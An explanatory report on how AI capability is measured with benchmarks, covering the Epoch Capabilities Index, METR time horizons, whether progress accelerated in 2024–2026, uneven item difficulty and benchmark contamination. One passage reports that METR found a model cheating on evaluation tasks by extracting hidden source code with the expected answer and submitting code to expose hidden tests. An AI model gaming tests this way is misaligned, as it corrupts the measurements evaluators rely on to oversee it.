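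With real benchmarks the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so researchers look for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had taken every test. Some scores came from tests that Epoch AI ran itself in a consistent way, and others came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The researchers left out models tested on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests together.

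They fitted the equation by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

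The anchor is a convention, like 0 °C, and can't be used to determine WinoGrande's absolute difficulty. Relative values are enough here, because the pace of progress is a difference between two models' capabilities, and the designers want to know how far their test lies above the models of the day.

The ECI uses the same equation, but Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither the ECI nor the original study uses release dates or computing power in the fit, so any rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption of the method.

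Ho and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results. Their equation accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. Replacing its curve with a straight line between 0% and 100% worked equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little. Changing the anchor also made little difference. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks, the estimated yearly growth usually stayed within about a fifth of its original value.

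The benchmarks are a more serious limitation. They lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and some contain many errors. The fit also uses only each benchmark's average score, not the results on individual items. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice as much without adding any new information about the models.

### Dividing the designers' error

Suppose other benchmarks show capability growing by 15 points a year. After 0.75 years, the best model's capability is 150 + 0.75 × 15 = 161.25. Since it scores 50% on the new test, the test's difficulty is also 161.25.

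The designers had expected capability to be 157.5 on that day, 7.5 points below their estimate of 165 for the test's difficulty. Capability was 3.75 points higher than they expected and difficulty was 3.75 points lower, so faster progress and an easier test each account for half of the error.

When the gap is measured in months, each error's share depends on which one is corrected first. With the right growth rate but the wrong difficulty, the designers would have predicted 50% after one year. Correcting the speed first therefore takes six months off their forecast, and correcting the difficulty then takes off another three. If they correct the difficulty first, each correction takes off 4.5 months. Capability points avoid this problem because the two errors add up on any given day.

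The answer is also imprecise because the capability estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, at an ECI of 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. If the capability of 161.25 in the example were uncertain by three points either way, faster progress could explain anything from 0.75 to 6.75 of the 7.5 points, or 10% to 90% of the error. A trend estimated from many models would narrow that range. The designers should also leave their own benchmark out of the estimate, because its surprising score would otherwise increase the growth rate used to explain that score.

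Even an exact division wouldn't prove that the designers had misjudged the tasks. In this calculation, anything that raises scores on their test but not on others looks like lower difficulty, including leaked answers, a shortcut or a generous harness. The evaluator of the contract-law test was therefore right to rerun the model without the search tool and the leaked questions before trying to explain the remaining 17 points.

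The method assumes that each benchmark's difficulty stays the same over the years. If the answers to every benchmark leaked into training data at the same rate, all the tests would become easier together, and the fit would attribute the higher scores to rising capability. Perhaps only 12 of the 15 points of yearly growth in the example would be real, and we couldn't tell from the scores alone.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether companies were tuning their models for the famous tests, which would make the models look more capable on those tests. They compared benchmarks whose scores the leading companies had published with benchmarks none of them had reported. The models did look more capable on the first group, by 0.12 units, or about an eighth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced a difference as large. With nine benchmarks in one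 group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated scores in which the rate of capability growth suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months. However, it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detection is little more than a reason to look more closely.

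### Steady progress can look sudden

Early results often look dramatic because models fail a benchmark for years and then solve it within months. In the logistic model, this can happen even when AI improves at a constant pace. Rearranging the equation gives ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*). The left side is −2.197 at a score of 10% and 2.197 at 90%, so rising from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/*a* points of capability. With a slope of 0.3, that is 14.6 points, or slightly less than a year at 15 points a year. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, it is 55 points, or more than three and a half years at the same pace.

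The next table follows two tests of difficulty 165 while capability grows by a steady 15 points a year.

| Years since launch | Capability | Score with slope 0.3 | Score with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 135 | 0.01% | 8% |
| 0 | 150 | 1% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 157.5 | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 165 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 172.5 | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 180 | 99% | 77% |

On the steeper test, the score rose by about one percentage point in the year before launch. At that rate it would reach 50% after about 45 years, but it gets there in one year.

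Real scores show the contrast too. Epoch AI has published models' ECI values alongside their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult American school contest. GSM8K scores rose gradually, from 7% for a model with an ECI of 95 to 34% at 105, 70% at 117 and 92% at 126. On the mock contest, GPT-4 scored 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later, scored 7%. Six months after that, OpenAI's o1 scored 73%.

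Part of this leap was faster progress. The ECI rose by about 4 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 11 from there to o1, in less than half the time. But each ECI point also corresponded to a larger gain on the test, about six percentage points in the later period compared with about one and a half in the earlier one. Someone who looked only at the mock contest would have greatly overestimated how much progress had sped up. This comparison is a little circular, since the contest is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI.

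Steep curves also make new benchmarks look harder than they are. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat start of the curve, where many combinations of difficulty and slope fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast based on such an estimate would predict too late a date for beating the benchmark, even if it got the pace of AI progress right.

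Several benchmarks being beaten in quick succession is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Designers tend to make tests slightly too hard for the best current models, so tests built in the same year may be similarly difficult. Steady progress would then lead models to beat them all at about the same time. Ho and colleagues warn that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks can mislead people who don't know the benchmarks' relative difficulty or how steeply scores on each rise with model capability.

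### When items are bunched together

The slope depends on how spread out the items' difficulties are. In the simplest picture, a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its capability and fails the rest, so its score is the share of items it solves. The score rises quickly if the difficulties are close together, because capability passes most of them in a short time, and slowly if they are far apart. A slope of 0.3 corresponds to item difficulties with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a slope of 0.08 to one of about 23.

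In practice, a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Truong and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark's score as the average of S-curves, one for each item. The average is smooth only if the items' difficulties are spread smoothly.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items. Twenty have difficulties between 140 and 160, 150 are between 160 and 165, and the other 30 are between 175 and 180. Capability again grows by 15 points a year. When it reaches 160, the score is 10%. Four months later the score is 85%, and it stays there for the next eight months because no items have difficulties between 165 and 175. A newspaper might report a breakthrough and then a stall, although the model improved at the same rate throughout. If the 200 items had been spread evenly from 140 to 180, the score would have risen by 12.5 percentage points in the first four months and by 25 in the next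 eight.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, develop this idea and measure how common such unevenness is. They describe a benchmark as a set of equally weighted items placed along a line from easy to hard. The difference between two models' scores depends on how the models differ at each level of difficulty and on how many items the designers happened to include at that level. Two models that differ only on hard problems will get nearly the same score on a test made mostly of easy ones.

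The paper measures unevenness as the average distance the items would have to move to be spread evenly along the line, which has length 1. This distance is 0 for a perfectly even test and close to 0.25 when nearly all the items sit in the middle. The researchers prove that it limits how much the score gap between two models can differ from their gap on an evenly spread test, provided the models' relative strength doesn't change too abruptly with difficulty. They use an even spread as a neutral standard when nobody has said which difficulties matter most, and don't claim it is always best.

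Their other measure is the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, its score may not change. Repeating the test won't reveal the improvement, because the test has no items in that range.

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks. For most, they ran 12 language models of very different strengths, with up to 32 attempts at each item. For tests of AI agents, they used published results. In ten benchmarks, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. Eight benchmarks had a single gap at least that wide.

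Some of the gaps are about the size expected in short tests. The largest gap in AIME24, a contest paper with 30 problems, is 0.179, and 30 items scattered at random would leave one of about 0.14. But the largest gap in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is 0.165, compared with about 0.035 for random scattering. The researchers had a language model rewrite existing items to fall inside the gaps, and people checked the final versions. Adding three of these items to each of eight benchmarks shrank the total size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

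Bunching of items at similar difficulties may have contributed to the jump on MATH in 2022, but these results can't establish that it did. MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from that benchmark, is one of the most uneven tests in the study, at 0.164. However, the researchers measured difficulty with much newer models, and an item's difficulty may differ for the models of 2022. The figure also doesn't show where on the difficulty scale the items are bunched.

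The gaps also can't be converted into months, because each benchmark has its own scale from 0 to 1. A tenth of that scale may represent two points of capability on one test and ten on another. To predict how quickly models will solve a cluster of closely spaced items, a designer would need to know the items' difficulties on a scale shared with other benchmarks and how fast models are improving on it.

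### One number for capability

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a single number describes what an AI system can do. If that were true, the same tests would be harder for every test-taker. If one test-taker scored above 50% on test A and below 50% on test B, its capability would lie between the two difficulties, so B would be the harder test. No other test-taker could then score below 50% on A and above 50% on B.

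People and AI models have broken this rule. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on science questions such as GPQA, while many models do the reverse. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are different scales, so designers who judge a test by how much people struggle with it can easily misjudge how hard it is for AI.

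Models with similar general capability can also have different strengths. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended reasoning), o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have an ECI of 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the mock mathematics contest. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified than its general capability would suggest, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

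This can distort estimates of how much of a surprise came from speed and how much from difficulty. Suppose the designers' new benchmark is a mathematics test and its difficulty really is 165, as they believed. A new training method makes models better at mathematics by 20 points a year, while their general capability grows by 15. The models reach 50% after 0.75 years. Using the general figure, the designers would calculate a difficulty of 161.25 and conclude that they had overrated the test by 3.75 points. In fact, the whole surprise came from fast progress in mathematics.

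One response is to estimate several capabilities at once. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post estimates four, which its authors interpret as abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and the skills behind older question-answering tests. Using four capabilities predicted scores left out of the fitting better than using one, by about 30 times the margin's stated uncertainty.

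But estimating four capabilities takes much more data than estimating one, and the authors had only 6% of the possible scores. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of capabilities, so the authors had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The data can override that assumption, but it is a problem for anyone measuring how fast models improve, because it presumes improvement. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs ranked some of the human groups and older models differently from the other six.

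A simpler approach is to estimate growth from other tests of the same kind. Truong and colleagues found that a capability estimated on one benchmark could predict scores on another when both were designed to measure the same thing. The designers of the mathematics test could look only at other mathematics tests, find growth of 20 points a year and conclude correctly that they had judged the difficulty well. However, they would have fewer scores, and fewer models scored on more than one test, so their estimate of the pace would be less certain. It would also cover only mathematics, and AI might be improving at a different pace in other areas.

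## Has AI capability as a whole moved faster than expected?

To find out how much of an early result came from fast progress, a benchmark's designers need a measure of progress that doesn't depend on their own test. Two measures, the ECI and the time horizon, cover enough tasks to be useful. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. But the ECI's newer pace has been fairly steady, so extending that trend would have predicted the scores of early 2026 well.

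### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models, covering December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new record when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that met at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that gave the smallest errors.

The best date for the change in pace was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although these two rates give about 85%.

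The estimate is rough because it rests on only seventeen data points. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, and the middle 90% of results put the newer pace at 1.3 to 3.1 times the older one and the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI also compared the two on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of the resamples on one criterion and in about 80% on the stricter one.

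The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The method may have placed the bend too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start before the jump to reach the higher scores after it.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump and compared eight possible curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. It did this for the ECI, for time horizons and for an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. On all three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher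 and improved two to three times as fast.

Several steadily accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as a single change in pace did, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. They also can't show which change in AI development was responsible, because within a few months developers let models do more computation while answering, trained them to reason in writing, and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

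Epoch AI has since extended the two lines to 2026. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was already nearly 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older models' pace.

### From seconds to days

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by giving it a large set of tasks, mainly in software, that people have also done. The horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time people took, regardless of how long the model takes.

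The table uses METR's estimates as listed by Epoch AI. The last column is calculated from each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 8.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 4.3 months |

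METR originally estimated that the horizons doubled about every seven months. The table suggests that this estimate fit the years up to mid-2024 well and that the pace then rose. Epoch AI applied its bend-finding method to the horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which was smaller than the speed-up in the ECI but came at a similar time.

The estimates for the best models are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. At the lower end, the last doubling time in the table would be 6.7 months, with no sign of a speed-up, and at the upper end it would be 2.8 months. By late 2025, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average score of 75% on them, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit.

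In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. But in June METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

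METR published another update on 20 November 2026. Its title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are estimates, so any error in them would carry over to the time horizons.

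### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Progress on the ECI in the first half of 2026 appears to have kept to the newer trend. The best score rose from 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), a rate of 15 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score, and by then the trend line was 2 points above it, or about seven weeks of progress. Records come at irregular intervals, so this gap is too short to show a slowdown. If the trend continues, the best score will be about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

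A study of one company, Anthropic, points to a further speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

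The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR said the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic's models improved faster partly because the company was catching up with its competitors. Its models improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5 led the field. The best score from any company sped up much less over the same two periods, from about 15 points a year to about 18. These rates depend heavily on the choice of start and end dates, so the small increase for the field may be noise.

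In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't fully check this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

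METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If it was, an ordinary year of progress would look fast by comparison.

### Faster than before, or faster than expected?

Whether the newer pace of progress is surprising depends on which trend people used to predict it. Suppose a designer finished a benchmark of difficulty 160 in August 2025, when GPT-5 had the highest ECI, 150. At the older pace of 8.3 points a year, the best model would reach 160 in October 2026 and score about 50% on the test.

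She could instead have used the eleven months since the first reasoning models, when the best score rose from 136.6 to 150, or about 15 points a year. At that pace a model would reach 160 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 161.7, came out on 23 April 2026, about two weeks later than this trend predicted and six months earlier than the older trend predicted. This example makes the second forecast look slightly better than it should, because it uses Epoch AI's current estimates, which nobody had in 2025.

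Choosing the newer trend in 2025 would also have been risky, because it was based on less than a year of data and a designer might reasonably have treated the reasoning models as a one-time jump. A cautious forecast would have covered both dates.

The acceleration of 2024 can't explain the largest error in the forecasting record, because the jump on MATH came in June 2022, well before the acceleration could plausibly have begun. The more accurate forecasts for 2025 were made after the first reasoning models appeared.

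### Could the measures share a distortion?

The case for a general acceleration rests on several measures that agree, but they may agree because they share a bias towards tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Benchmarks favour these tasks because they are easy to mark, and reinforcement learning works best on them. If developers concentrate their training on such tasks, scores on many benchmarks will rise together, and an index built from those scores will rise faster than ability on other kinds of work.

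Epoch AI raises this problem in its own analysis. The three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming. A fourth, based on an updated version of the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training, so this result fits the objection well. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

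Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that companies tune their models for famous benchmarks. But this doesn't rule out that companies train for checkable tasks in general, which would raise scores on famous and obscure benchmarks alike.

An essay called *General capability* goes further and describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that tests and models develop in response to each other. It cites the 2024 acceleration as a case where this matters. It also compares the ECI to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on both scales, so going from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as going from 120 to 130. If each point above 127, the best score when the pace changed, represented about half as much ability as a point below it, the acceleration would disappear.

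This second criticism matters less to benchmark designers than to people who want to know how much more capable AI has become. Designers need to know when a model will reach their test's difficulty, and stretching part of the scale doesn't change that date. But the bias towards checkable tasks does matter to designers whose test covers work that is harder to check, such as legal judgement, because the index may predict far too early a date.

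### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show that the best models are weaker at such work than at coding, but not how fast models are improving at it. Measuring that would require scores from several generations of models on the same tasks.

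In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in their work, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply. He reports that, for OpenAI's internal tasks, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes this gap to benchmarks using clear-cut tasks and leaving out the messiness of ordinary work.

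Naam's data come closer to what most people mean by capability, but employees choose which tasks to give a model, and they may hand over harder work as the models improve. A fixed test avoids this problem. A task that takes a person four hours in October may be harder than a four-hour task in June, so the horizon would grow slowly even if the models were improving fast. Five months is also a short period. The data give good reason to doubt that benchmark horizons apply directly to office work, but weaker reason to think that progress has been slow.

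### Did models improve most on hard problems?

Progress could also be uneven between easy and hard tasks of the same kind. If recent models improved most on hard problems, AI would beat a hard benchmark sooner than a general index predicted. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility.

They began with METR's tasks, grouped by how long people need to complete them, and calculated how many percentage points a year success rates rose before and after September 2024.

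| Time people need | Before | After | After, as predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

A general rise in ability explains most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones in the first two columns of figures. The last column shows the gains predicted if models had a single ability that rose over time while each task's difficulty stayed the same. It also has the fastest gains on tasks of 15–60 minutes. Scores on the shortest tasks were already near 100% and had little room to rise, while longer tasks had reached the steep part of the S-curve. A general rise doesn't explain the whole shift, because success on the longest tasks rose by 21 points a year instead of the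 predicted 13.

That extra gain might come from the harness. Evaluators almost always run newer models with newer harnesses, so METR's data can't separate their effects. Meng and colleagues therefore used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without a harness. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard.

They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Then they asked whether models released after September 2024 solved more hard problems than that ability predicted, using the equation

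ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *αθ* + *c* + *δ* × *post*

*p* is the chance that the model solves a hard problem, *θ* is its ability, *c* reflects how easy the problem is, and *post* is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones. The slope *α* measures how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability, compared with the other problems. The quantity of interest is *δ*, the later models' extra success on hard problems, which would be zero if one general ability explained all the results.

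A steeper slope and an extra gain look much alike in the data, so the researchers couldn't estimate *α* and *δ* together and instead fixed *α* at three values. With *α* at 1, the most cautious value, *δ* was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.67. A *δ* of 0.40 would raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. Their best estimate of *α* was 0.83, which gives a larger *δ* of 0.74. The effect would vanish only if *α* were about 1.22.

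The gain depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15. When the researchers resampled whole families of models instead of individual problems, the interval included zero, but the test was weak because there were only 11 families. All the problems come from programming contests and need only short solutions, so the result may not hold for long tasks or other subjects.

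Even taken at face value, this effect would make most benchmark results arrive only slightly earlier. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, a model needs about 1.4 more ECI points to go from 18% to 25%, which takes five weeks at 15 points a year. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same gain would take about four months. Extra progress on hard problems could therefore explain a benchmark being beaten a few weeks or months early, but hardly years early.

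### Measures that would help

The most useful new evidence would come from tasks that developers can't easily train models for, such as predicting future events, where the answers can't be in the training data. ForecastBench results suggest steady progress outside mathematics and programming, though they cover only a short period and are subject to the dispute about market prices.

For open-ended work, evaluators could give the same private tasks to each new generation of models and have experts judge the results without knowing which model or person produced them. Keeping the tasks fixed would avoid the main weakness in Naam's data. Running every model both with its own harness and with a common one would show how much of the gain came from the model. Meng and colleagues suggest a mathematics benchmark without a harness, where the share of people who solve each problem would measure its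 difficulty independently of AI.

Such tests could measure progress from now on, but they would reveal little about 2024. Companies no longer offer the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can run them on a new benchmark. METR had the same problem when it re-estimated its time horizons. To recognise the next change of pace, evaluators need to test today's models on those tasks while the models are still available.

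## When is a test easier than it looks?

If the score on one benchmark is well ahead of the ECI and scores on similar tests, the reason probably lies in that benchmark. Its answers may have leaked, its questions may contain clues to their answers, the way its designers selected items may have made the first scores too low, or that year's problems may have been easy. Evaluators can test for each of these and roughly bound how much of an early score each could explain.

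### Contamination

The most direct test for contamination compares a model's score on published items with its score on similar items written after its training ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) made this comparison for SWE-bench, the family of programming tests that includes SWE-bench Verified. Leading systems at the time had reported scores above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. On new tasks of the same type, the success rate was 22.96% for software projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% for other projects.

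Leaked answers may not explain the whole gap of about 40 points. The fresh tasks may also be harder, because engineers had already removed many unclear and unfairly marked tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The four-point difference between the two groups of fresh tasks may come from the models' familiarity with well-known projects, or one group may have been easier.

Altering the old items avoids this problem because the task stays the same. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently throughout each project, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the problem descriptions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. They ran each project's tests on the changed code to confirm that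 the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures come from only 300 tasks, which the researchers chose because they showed the strongest evidence of leakage, so Gemini's score probably fell more than it would have on the full benchmark. For the other three models, changing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2 points.

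The disguise might simply make any task harder. In a check on 110 tasks created after its release, GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 (17.27%), with or without the disguise. If the disguise had cut its success by about a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones.

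However, the falls in the table measure more than memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, but that wouldn't show that the programmer had been cheating. In one Django task, the AI agent needed 217 actions when the code was disguised and 37 when it wasn't, but submitted the same fix both times.

If a share *c* of the items has leaked and the model would otherwise solve a share *s* of them, memorised answers can add at most *c*(1 − *s*) to its score, which is the gain from perfect recall. Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each problem description to the models bit by bit, without the code, and judge what else the models could recall. Every model recalled details of the fix or the hidden tests for more than 18% of the tasks. With *c* at 0.18, GPT-5.4-mini's score of 46.8% would be 35.1% without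 the leaked answers, a difference of 11.7 points. The measured fall was 11.2 points, but the close match may be a coincidence, since a model doesn't necessarily use everything it can recall.

If the ECI grows by 15 points a year, an 11-point difference in score in the middle of the S-curve equals about five weeks of progress on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, and nearly five months on one with a slope of 0.08. Contamination on this scale could explain a result that came a few months early, but not one that came years early. If the whole answer key had leaked, though, a model could reach almost any score by recalling the answers.

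An equal score on fresh items would rule out a large effect from leaking, provided the old and new items are equally difficult. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be short and formulaic, and are more likely to appear repeatedly online. Models may therefore do better on leaked items even if the leak didn't help them. The paper proposes measuring each item's difficulty by the share of models released before the benchmark that solve it, and then comparing items of equal difficulty.

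Chance can also look like contamination. If an evaluator labels items as suspicious partly because a model got them right, the suspicious group will contain more lucky answers, which raises its average score. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of results to choose the groups and another to measure accuracy.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers, which raised its scores, and faulty marking, which lowered them. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model then has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

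Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it released 500 that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*).

The smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, was still easy in some ways. Engineers estimated that about 90% of the fixes would take under an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the tasks came from Django, and half dated from 2020 or earlier. Models had probably trained on the projects' code, and perhaps on the fixes. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite earlier work that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model.

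Brand and Denain also examined 40 of the 85 tasks that all five of the best systems at the time had failed, and found that 14 were faulty. If the same proportion held for all 85, the faulty ones would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Allowing for faults among tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and published its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and asked at least six engineers to review each. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. This is well above Brand and Denain's estimate, although they too had judged strictly. Reviewers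 can reasonably disagree about how much an engineer should be able to infer from a vague description.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem correctly but gives its function another name will fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For one task, a human programmer had fixed three related bugs at once. The tests covered all three bugs but the description covered only one, so a model that did exactly what the description asked would fail.

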